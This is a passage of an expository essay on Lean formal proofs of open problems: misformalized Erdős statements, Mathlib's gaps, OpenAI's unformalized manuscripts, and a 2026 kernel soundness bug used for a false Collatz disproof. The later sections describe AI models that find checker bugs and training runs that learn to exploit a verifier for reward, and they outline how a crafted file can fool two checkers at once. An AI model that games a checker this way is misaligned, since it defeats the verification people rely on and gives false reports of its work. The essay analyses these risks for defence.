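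Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a Lean proof that meets both bounds. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, rewrote it in ordinary prose and describes the problem as the first in Bloom's catalogue regarded as fully resolved by AI working autonomously. Because the original wording is ambiguous, somebody still had to decide what Erdős meant, and *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) classes the result as an affirmative answer to a strengthened formulation.

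Problem 650 needed less interpretation. It concerns a set of *m* positive integers and an interval twice as long as the largest of them. Erdős asked how many disjoint pairs (*a*, *b*) must exist, where *a* is in the set and *b* is a multiple of *a* in the interval. Tang (2026) reports the exact answer, which is the smaller of *m* and 2√*m* rounded up, or six pairs for nine integers. ChatGPT proposed the strategy, and Aristotle completed the details and checked them in Lean. People wrote the published proof, so a mathematician can compare its theorem with Erdős's question without reading Lean.

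*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on the Formal Conjectures collection, which ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then marked as open. In this system, a Gemini model drafts Lean proofs, revises them in response to Lean's errors and can pass individual goals to AlphaProof. It solved nine of the statements, for a few hundred dollars each. The nine include two parts each of Problems 12 and 741, and two are variants of the problems they are numbered after. AlphaProof working alone, as a tree search, solved none of them.

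After each success, experts compared the Lean statement with the original conjecture, since the two could differ. Problem 125 takes the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, adds them to the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, and asks whether the resulting set has positive density. Nexus first solved it with "density" read as natural density, the limit of the set's share of the numbers up to *N*. That limit need not exist, so showing that the share never converges is enough to refute the claim. The corrected statement uses lower density, so a refutation has to show that the share keeps returning to values arbitrarily close to zero as *N* grows. Nexus then proved this as well. It also solved the first part of Problem 741 twice, before and after a similar correction.

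The collection isn't easy for these systems. Early runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and Nexus with modest budgets solved none of a random sample of 100 of its open statements. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved, three of them because a solution was already in the literature.

### Why an unsolved problem is more exposed

When mathematicians formalize a theorem they can already prove, the proof tests the statement. If a hypothesis is missing, the proof fails at the step that needs it. If the statement is too weak, the proof is shorter than expected. An open problem has no known proof to provide this check, so a misstatement can go unnoticed in a collection until someone solves the misstated version.

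Automated search makes misstatements a bigger problem because it attempts every statement and proves the easier ones. In the audited sample, 3 of 100 statements weakened the intended claim. If the same share applied to the 353 Erdős statements, about eleven would be too weak, more than the nine that Nexus solved. The true share could be quite different, and a weakened problem may still be hard. But even a small error rate across the collection can become a large one among the solved problems, all of which have valid Lean proofs.

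### What people do about it

One check is to have a second model translate the Lean statement back into prose and compare the result with the original problem. This can reveal a missing hypothesis, but it doesn't expose the error in `n - 1 + 1 = n`. The translation looks correct because the error is in how Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers. The easier version of Problem 124 would also pass, because it matches the wording in the two later collections.

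A new translation can be checked by proving it equivalent to a trusted one, as AlphaProof's developers did. This works only if the trusted translation is right, and two translations of a faulty source will agree with each other. The method is also difficult to apply to open problems, because any two true statements are equivalent, even unrelated ones. The easier version of Problem 124 now has a proof, so proving it equivalent to the harder version would mean proving the harder version.

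Testing consequences works well for definitions. Contributors to Formal Conjectures test new definitions with small theorems that should hold, and these tests and basic facts make up 36% of the collection. A test that *x* + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same idea when a Gemini model translated 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Before attempting a conjecture, Nexus had to prove that the Lean definition gave the correct first terms of the sequence. The terms can be right even when the conjecture about them lacks a condition, so people still had to review the results by hand. They confirmed 44 new proofs of correctly stated conjectures.

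Trying to prove both a statement and its negation catches many false or trivial statements. AlphaProof does this for new submissions to Formal Conjectures, and when the maintainers inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalizations. In Problem 918, about infinite graphs, AlphaProof found one trivial solution and readers of Bloom's site found another. These discoveries clarified a discrepancy between two papers. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal required certain parts of the graph to need *at most* ℵ₀ colors, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number, but a 1969 paper by Erdős left out "at most".

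A misstated problem may be as hard to settle as a correctly stated one. The audited sample contained four statements that nobody could prove as written, and AlphaProof didn't disprove any of them in ten runs with 16,000 simulations per problem.

The remaining check is expert review. Formal Conjectures requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution, so the 14 unfaithful statements had all passed it. Reviewers also have to choose between readings. For the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), one of the authors picked the statement that best represented each problem whenever Formal Conjectures offered several. Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can decide, and Erdős died in 1996. Green was able to clarify Problem 57 on his own list. After Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, he explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The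 researchers then found a likely counterexample to the complex version numerically, and Nexus proved that it was one.

### One statement instead of a whole proof

Defenders of formal proof can reply that checking a formal statement is still much less work than refereeing. A reviewer has to read only one statement, however long the proof is, and Bloom settled the main question about Problem 124 on the day the news reached the forum. Reviewers can also check a statement before anyone has a proof, when it can't have been adjusted to fit one. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, appeared in 2026, Formal Conjectures already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof against that statement confirmed the result.

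Participants in Rute's discussion wanted agreed target files of this kind for many open problems. Comparator, a checking tool, requires such a file anyway. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI thought that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, at least, had been thoroughly scrutinized. Timothy Chow agreed that well-known conjectures were more manageable. For an ordinary lemma in a preprint, he thought it "very hard" for the average referee to check that the Lean theorem matches the printed one, even with a cooperative author.

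How much a reviewer has to read also depends on the definitions behind the statement. *OEIS Open* (2026) considers the risk of misformalization relatively low for conjectures about integer sequences, because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations. One of Robin Hartshorne's conjectures in algebraic geometry takes only a few lines in Formal Conjectures, but those lines use Lean definitions of vector bundles, projective space and a splitting, each of which has to be correct. The collection contains 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its problems need and Mathlib doesn't yet have.

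## Mathlib: which open problems Lean can state

Formal Conjectures needs its 251 files of definitions because Lean can check a statement only if every term in it has a definition. Take the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set is a closed, bounded set that contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture a Kakeya set in *n*-dimensional space always has dimension *n*. In Lean, the three-dimensional case might look like this:

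```lean
abbrev Space := EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)

def IsKakeya (K : Set Space) : Prop :=
  IsCompact K ∧ ∀ v : Space, ‖v‖ = 1 →
    ∃ x : Space, segment ℝ x (x + v) ⊆ K

theorem kakeya (K : Set Space) (hK : IsKakeya K) :
    dimH K = 3 := by sorry
```

Mathlib already defines the space, the segment and `dimH`, a notion of dimension that still makes sense for sets of zero volume, so the statement needs only one new definition, `IsKakeya`.

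Proving the theorem takes far more work than stating it. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this case in 2025, and like most mathematicians they could cite earlier theorems by name. In Lean, an author has to find each cited theorem in Mathlib, prove it first, or declare it as an axiom. Declaring an axiom takes little work but weakens the result. In his discussion of Lean proofs of unsolved problems, Rute reckons that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

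### What Mathlib has and what it lacks

By January 2025, people had made more than 20,000 contributions to Mathlib, according to Lean FRO's *About*, a page by the non-profit that develops Lean. That number doesn't show which subjects the library covers. A better guide is lean-eval, a benchmark that the same organization launched in June 2026. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* describes its problems as ones that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. The setup shows where the gaps are:

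| Theorem in lean-eval | Terms added to state it |
|---|---|
| Every finite solvable group is the Galois group of some extension of the rationals | none |
| The sixth homotopy group of the three-dimensional sphere is cyclic of order 12 | none |
| Every Kakeya set in three dimensions has dimension 3 | Kakeya set |
| The boundary of the Mandelbrot set has dimension 2 | Mandelbrot set |
| A simply connected space with nearly constant positive curvature is a smooth sphere | the curvature condition, and the compatibility of a connection with a metric |
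| Every smooth proper curve has a Jacobian | genus, Jacobian |

This selection is small, but it suggests that Mathlib's definitions cover algebra better than differential geometry. The first two theorems are hard to prove, but stating them requires no new definitions.

Graph theory also had gaps. Yaël Dillies, whom Google DeepMind pays to work on the problem, wrote in Rute's discussion in December 2025 that current work was on planar graphs and a standard model of random graphs, because many Erdős problems use them. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers counted over 4,000 lines in the folder where Formal Conjectures keeps material meant for Mathlib, and asked whether anyone was working to empty it.

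Moving the code into Mathlib is slow partly because a definition needs supporting lemmas. Myers distinguished between having enough lemmas to be confident that a definition means what its author intended and having enough to prove significant theorems with it.

The definition of a Kakeya set shows how one test can miss a mistake that another catches. An obvious test is to prove that a ball of radius 1 satisfies `IsKakeya`. But suppose the definition had two quantifiers swapped, so that it required one point *x* from which unit segments run in every direction. A set would then have to contain a whole ball of radius 1, which makes the theorem trivial. The ball satisfies both definitions, so testing it misses the mistake. Testing half of the ball catches it, because the half-ball satisfies only the correct definition. It contains a unit segment in every direction, since a segment that would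 point out of it can end at the center instead of starting there, but it doesn't contain a full ball of radius 1.

A few easy lemmas like these would be enough to trust the definition, but they would be almost no help in proving the theorem, which requires estimates of how much thin tubes around the segments can overlap. Easy lemmas are enough for a collection of open problems, but a prover working on those problems needs lemmas it can use in proofs, such as these estimates.

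### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

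Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that means roughly 156 had one and 216 did not. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a vaguer figure from a company representative, who said that about half the results were released without full verification.

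The 42% doesn't measure the share of research mathematics that Mathlib covers. Some of the missing Lean proofs may have needed definitions that don't exist yet, and others may simply have been unfinished. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI described the results as being at different stages of verification and promised further formalizations as they became available. In August, when OpenAI had only a handful of results to announce, it formalized the proofs, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the figure as 42% at the end of November. If that number was up to date, OpenAI had added few Lean proofs in almost eight weeks.

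The share of manuscripts with a Lean proof probably varies by field. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof. If he meant one of the seven, the result is consistent with an overall rate of 42%, since a random sample of seven would include at most one with a Lean proof about 13% of the time. If he meant one of the 30, the rate in number theory was far lower than in the other fields.

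On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). At least one of the three was about algebraic geometry. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae cites a Scientific American report that credits outside experts.

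According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is expected, since Lean is very good at catching sign errors. But it is weak evidence that the formalized results are safer, because all three withdrawals resulted from a single mistake and more than half of the results had no Lean proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts that have not been formalized, which are the majority. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have spared referees some work, but it would also have favored the subjects that are easiest to formalize in Lean.

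### Navier–Stokes: a Lean proof that doesn't match the paper

A month earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI says it need not, because a vortex can intensify until the solution breaks down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and check it in Lean.

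Then a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code reflects a genuine solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, Lean checked a different proof from the one mathematicians have been trying to read, so the theorem is well supported but the paper's proof remains unverified. A reader who finds a gap in the paper can't use the Lean file to resolve it, because the Lean proof may take a different route at that point. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has only called the problem "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, and its rules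 require a long review.

Other mathematicians had already begun to treat a Lean proof as a condition for announcing a result. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related equations with Levent Alpöge, published three results that Lean had verified and held back a fourth because its verification wasn't finished. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes this as a new use of Lean, a kind of time stamp for claiming a theorem before anyone has written it up properly.

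### How much longer is a formal proof?

The same post gives the usual measure of the extra work, the de Bruijn factor:

$$\text{de Bruijn factor}=\frac{\text{length of the formal proof}}{\text{length of the human proof}}.$$

For the earlier theorem about even numbers, the human proof fits on one line (if *a* = 2*w*₁ and *b* = 2*w*₂, then *a* + *b* = 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂)) and the Lean proof has five tactics, so the factor is about 5. Gaps in Mathlib can make the factor much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper has 1,000 lines and its own arguments take 5,000 lines of Lean. If Mathlib contains everything the paper cites, the factor is 5. If the paper also cites a theorem that Mathlib lacks, and that theorem takes 50,000 lines to prove, the total is 55,000 lines and the factor is 55. For the next paper that cites the theorem, the factor returns to 5, but only if somebody has put the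 theorem where others can use it.

The blog's author suspected that the factor is very large in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory computations need, and that this explains why so few of the field's theorems existed in Lean. A commenter supported this with a figure of around 1,000 for three developments on multi-tape Turing machines in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Most of the work in them is tracking what is on each tape. The figure is informal and the subject is unusually tedious, so it isn't typical. Another commenter, who pointed to a largely AI-written Lean library for complexity theory, thought that having a model write the code affects its length much more than the subject does. DeepSeek's ten-page proof of an olympiad problem would fit that view.

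Some recent formal proofs are very long. In July 2026, according to Lean FRO, people working with AI submitted a 1.2-million-line refutation of an Erdős conjecture about unit distances to lean-eval, and the Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026 is 17 million lines long.

### What provers do at the edge of the library

When Lean FRO launched lean-eval, it hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of the problems. A legacy version of Lean FRO's ranking lists Axiom Prover, a system from the company Axiom Math, first with 264 problems solved, including every theorem in the table above.

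This is impressive, but it can't show how quickly provers get worse as problems need more definitions that Mathlib lacks, because the benchmark is deliberately limited to problems that can nearly be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions. Most of them also have a published prose proof for a model to follow. An open problem has no such proof, and stating it may take much more than a page of new definitions.

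The problem about Jacobians comes closest to testing work outside the library. The Jacobian of a curve is a geometric object, usually of higher dimension, whose points can be added together. The benchmark leaves the Jacobian and the genus of the curve as `sorry`, so the prover has to define them and then prove several theorems about them. The most important is that, if *P* is a point on the curve, every map that sends *P* to zero and goes from the curve to an object of the same general kind as the Jacobian passes through the Jacobian in exactly one way. Only one object can have this property, up to isomorphism, so the theorem prevents the prover from defining the Jacobian as something else.

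However, the theorem applies only if the curve has a rational point, meaning a point whose coordinates lie in the chosen number system, and some curves have none. For those curves, a prover could define the Jacobian as a single point and the genus as 0, and all the required theorems would still hold. Comparator, which checks the submissions, would accept this. Somebody has to read a solution's definitions to rule it out.

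### A fixed limit or a cost?

Two years ago, it was reasonable to treat Mathlib's coverage as a limit on what Lean could verify, because volunteers wrote the library and large additions took teams of them years. The community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, began in December 2023.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had formalized the whole theorem, news that according to Computational Complexity "hardly caused a stir". The known proof depends on decades of work on elliptic curves and modular forms, and people or models had to formalize whatever part of that work Mathlib lacked. Six months earlier, Math, Inc.'s system Gauss had formalized the theorem about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. In both cases, the gaps in Mathlib lengthened the work but didn't prevent it.

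The same thing has since happened with new results:

| OpenAI result | Announced | State of the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of a Navier–Stokes flow | 8 September 2026 | complete, but different from the paper |
| 372 families of results | 6 October | about 42% of the main results |
| Local smoothing conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | 26 October | finished a day after the proof |
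| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | released with the proof |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | none released; the proof itself is unpublished |

The local smoothing conjecture is about how long waves can stay concentrated. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* reports that the model finished its proof on 18 October and the Lean version followed on the 19th. The Exponential Time Hypothesis belongs to computational complexity, the subject that had seemed too laborious for Lean in September. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve certain problems about yes-or-no variables substantially faster than exponential time. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the disproof with a Lean version at the request of the three specialists coordinating the review.

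On this evidence, the main obstacle to adding missing theorems is now cost, at least for a company with OpenAI's computing budget. It is less clear whether the cost is falling for everyone else. A lean-eval solution only has to be correct, and Lean FRO doesn't ask for code that others can read or reuse. A million lines written for one theorem may not help with the next, and a later version of Lean or Mathlib may break them. Several newer projects try to make the work reusable. Tau Ceti, which began in July 2026, is a library of AI-written mathematics built on top of Mathlib. People decide what it should cover, and AI systems review the contributions. Other projects are building libraries for computer science, statistics and economics.

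Missing definitions are harder, because Lean can't check whether a new one is right. This hardly matters for Kakeya sets, since mathematicians agree on what they are and a few lemmas can test the Lean definition. It matters more for the Yang–Mills problem, where the question is whether the quantum theory behind much of particle physics exists as a mathematical object. Mathematicians have more than one set of axioms for such an object. OpenAI says its model has proved existence in 1,147 pages, which the company has kept private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. A Lean proof would show that the argument is valid for one chosen definition of "exists", but the committee, or somebody else, would still have to judge whether that definition captures what physicists and mathematicians have been asking.

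## The false Collatz disproof of July 2026

Lean 4.9.0 accepted the bogus proofs from DeepSeek's small prover without the proofs reaching the kernel. In July 2026, Lean's kernel itself accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

The conjecture concerns a simple rule. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then do the same to the result. Starting from 6, this gives

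6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Some take a long time, such as 27, which takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way. By 2021, computers had checked every starting number up to nearly 300 billion billion, according to MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021), and most researchers believed the conjecture. If it is false, some larger number must have a sequence that either enters a different loop or grows forever.

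### Three days in July

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist who works on proof checkers, published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that such a number exists. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a separately written checker called nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. This chronology comes from the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

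A proof of `False` is much worse than one wrong theorem, because everything follows from it:

```lean
def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

def Collatz : Prop :=
  ∀ n : Nat, 0 < n → ∃ k, step^[k] n = 1

theorem collatz_fails (h : False) : ¬ Collatz := h.elim
theorem collatz_holds (h : False) : Collatz := h.elim
```

`step^[k]` means applying the rule *k* times. Both theorems are valid because each shows only what would follow from `False`. The bug supplied a proof of `False`, so Kumar could just as easily have "proved" the conjecture, and the episode provides no evidence about Collatz sequences.

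Accounts differ on whether Kumar knew the proof was false when he published it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* introduces the case as a sensational refutation that turned out to be wrong, which could suggest an honest mistake. But the release notes of Lean (2026) for the repaired version credit Kumar with discovering the bug and demonstrating how to exploit it together with a bug in nanoda. A formal-methods specialist who followed the case wrote that Kumar had found the bug and used the disproof as a stunt to launch his company, which builds on a rival checker he helped write. He therefore probably knew, although none of these accounts is his own.

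It is less clear how much of the work the AI model did. If Kumar asked it to look for bugs in Lean, it was doing security research. If he asked it only to settle the Collatz conjecture and it found the bug by itself, that would be much more worrying for anyone who trains models on Lean's verdicts.

### What the two checkers missed

The faulty part of the kernel handles inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A definition can be nested, meaning that the new type appears inside another one. A harmless example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

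```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

To check a nested definition, the kernel translates it into an auxiliary type with a simpler structure. For some unusual definitions, the translation dropped part of the original, so the kernel never checked that part. The postmortem calls this a mistake in the code rather than a flaw in Lean's theory.

An ordinary user could not have run into the bug by accident. Lean's kernel usually catches mistakes that the elaborator misses, but here the elaborator does the check that the kernel omitted, and it reports an error if somebody writes the bad definition in the normal way. Exploiting the bug took metaprogramming, which means writing code that runs inside Lean. In this case, the code passed a definition straight to the kernel.

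Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. It failed to check a type name in expressions that pick out one component of a structured object. Kumar's file had such an expression in the part that Lean's kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file.

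Kumar thought the two bugs were found so close together by coincidence, but according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, he could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had become good enough to find such bugs.

Other evidence supports Breitner's explanation. On 22 July, the developers had released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in one of Lean's text-handling functions while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. It used the fault to make Lean display a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the fault was not in the kernel and that the next version of Lean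 includes a fix.

### What each check covers

In December 2025, Jason Rute had warned on Lean Zulip that there was "no clear notion of" correctness in Lean for adversarial situations, among which he counted AI proofs. The available checks protect against different things:

| Check | What it is good for | Would it have stopped the Collatz file? |
|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | finding `sorry` and extra axioms | no, because the bug needs no axiom |
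| Comparator | making sure the theorem is the intended one, and keeping the submission's code away from the check | no, because it relied on the faulty kernel |
| nanoda, before its fix | catching faults in Lean's kernel | no, because of its own bug |
| nanoda, after its fix | the same | yes |
| lean4lean, another separate checker | catching faults it does not share with Lean's kernel | no, because it shares this one |

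Comparator stops many attacks because it exports the proof as plain data before checking it, so a program that interferes with Lean while it runs cannot affect the check. This was enough to stop the bug of 22 July, which worked only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's notes for that release, such code already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. The Collatz bug was in the definitions, so exporting the proof did not remove it.

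A second proof checker is not always independent of the first. Lean4lean's treatment of inductive types came from Lean's own kernel, so it had the same fault.

A more ambitious defence is to prove the checker correct. *Candle*, by Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, describes such a checker for HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a different logic from Lean's. They proved it correct in another proof assistant, HOL4. Kumar's company is based on Candle, so he has a commercial interest in showing that unverified kernels fail. Candle doesn't check Lean proofs, and its users must still trust HOL4 and their hardware. Mario Carneiro and others are working on a correctness proof for lean4lean, but they have not yet covered some parts, including nested inductive types.

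### Why a second checker helps less than it seems

The two checkers had different bugs, as the argument for cross-checking in Hindustan Times assumes, but the file still passed both. The chance that checkers *A* and *B* both accept a false proof is

$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ accept})=P(A\text{ accepts})\times P(B\text{ accepts}\mid A\text{ accepts}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker wrongly accepts one accidental error in a million. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same error only once in a trillion. But if somebody builds a file to fool both checkers, the second will almost certainly accept it whenever the first does. The risk then depends on whether each checker has a bug that the attacker can find. If there is an independent 20% chance of that for each, the chance for both is 4%, or one in 25.

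The attacker also has to fit both exploits into one file. This was possible in the Collatz case because Lean's kernel ignored the contents of the unchecked place, so Kumar or his model could put something there that nanoda would accept.

A second checker is still worth running. In this example it cuts the risk to a fifth, and it forces an attacker to find two bugs that exist at the same time. The benefit depends on keeping both up to date, as the developers recommended after the incident.

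### A checker inside a training loop

Reinforcement learning can find and exploit a checker's bugs even if nobody intends an attack. Suppose a model triggers a bug by chance once in ten million attempts. At that rate, a mathematician who submits 5,000 files over a career has a 0.05% chance of seeing it, while a training run with ten million attempts has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. After that, training makes the exploit more common. If the exploit yields a proof of `False`, the model can reuse it on every problem in the training set, including the open ones.

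Developers can make such exploits harder by restricting the code a model can submit. The Collatz exploit needed metaprogramming, so a training system that accepts only ordinary theorems and a fixed set of tactics would have blocked it, but the model could not then write its own tactics. This filter would not stop every exploit, since DeepSeek's prover triggered the Lean 4.9.0 fault with ordinary proof code.

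No one has shown that a model learned to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel during training. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and at least one outside observer has wondered whether the company found all of them through deliberate search or found some because a model exploited them for reward.

Defenders of Lean can point out that it has few known kernel bugs and that its developers fix them quickly. The August release, which followed a summer of close scrutiny, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix definite soundness bugs, one fixes a possible bug, and the rest mostly add further checks. Only two of the five bugs could get a false proof past comparator, and running nanoda as well protects against those. One of the added checks concerns the same kind of expression that nanoda had mishandled. Machine Logic notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and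 many other proof assistants.

For most informal mathematics, the alternative to a formal proof checker is a language model that judges proofs. It makes mistakes far more often than a proof checker's kernel, even on proofs that nobody designed to fool it. Its mistakes also have no single cause that a programmer can remove in an hour. After a kernel fix, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version to find which ones depended on the bug.

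This is a good reason to prefer Lean's verdict to a learned judge's. But the low error rate comes mostly from honest use, so it is little evidence of how long a model rewarded for every accepted proof would take to exploit a kernel bug. Such a bug is also more damaging than a judge's typical mistake, since a single one can make every statement provable.

### A $256 bet

After the incident, two formal-methods specialists made a public bet on whether a false proof will fool experts within a year. To count, an AI-generated Lean proof must claim a significant result and pass comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it on the Zulip forum, and finding the flaw must still take at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement of the theorem. The loser gives $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

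The person who expects this to happen has also worked in cybersecurity. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on tasks that a computer can check, and that models trained this way regularly learn to cheat. He also thinks nobody can guarantee the security of a complicated system, because attacks sometimes exploit things its designers never considered, such as the physics of memory chips. He doubts reviewers will catch every trick, because deliberately obscure code is hard to read.

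His opponent, who reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts will notice. Lean lets them inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel is likely to look wrong in at least one of them. The bad Collatz definition, for example, produces an error when someone tries to write it back out as ordinary source code or display it in the editor. Exploits that interfere with Lean's normal processing also have to call distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Because comparator exports a proof as plain data, experts can examine it without running the attacker's code.

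The Collatz file does not seem to have come close to fooling its reviewers. Three days passed before Gopinathan's report, but the cybersecurity specialist himself says everyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell it was cheating. Misstatements may be an easier way for him to win, since his opponent admits to having given them little thought. Still, when Aristotle solved the easier version of Erdős Problem 124, Thomas Bloom spotted the difference in about three hours.

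The opponent worries most about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof. He is confident that people can audit a short Lean file well, but models can now write far more code than anyone could read, as with the Riemann Hypothesis proof that appeared in November.

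## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's language model. He published no paper, and the proof consisted only of Lean code, about 17.5 million lines in 175,187 files. By the end of the next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had certified it as correct, although nobody had read it.

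### What the hypothesis claims

The Riemann zeta function starts from an infinite sum that is also a product over all the primes *p*:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\dots=\prod_{p}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The sum converges when the complex number *s* has real part greater than 1. There is exactly one way to extend the function smoothly to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

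The zeros matter because they control how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from a standard estimate. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi}$$

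for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For a trillion, that is about 1.1 million. Counting primes can confirm the bound for one value of *x* at a time, but a proof of the hypothesis makes it a theorem for all of them.

### Who did what

Alpöge chose the starting point, a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a similar question in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to bound the number *N* of points on a curve. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every one of these points, and zero *m* times over, as *x*³ is at 0 when *m* is 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros when repeated zeros count repeatedly, so

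$$N\cdot m\le D,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}.$$

If the degree is 1,000 and each zero is repeated 10 times, there can be at most 100 points. A higher multiplicity *m* gives a better bound. The usual way to show that a zero is repeated is to differentiate, but whole numbers can't be differentiated.

Alpöge's replacement is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift plays the role of multiplicity. By his account, Claude worked out that the chain needs about √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, or about 1,000 when *X* is a million. He credits Claude with most of the decisive steps near the end. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he concedes that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense" and refers readers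 to the Lean code.

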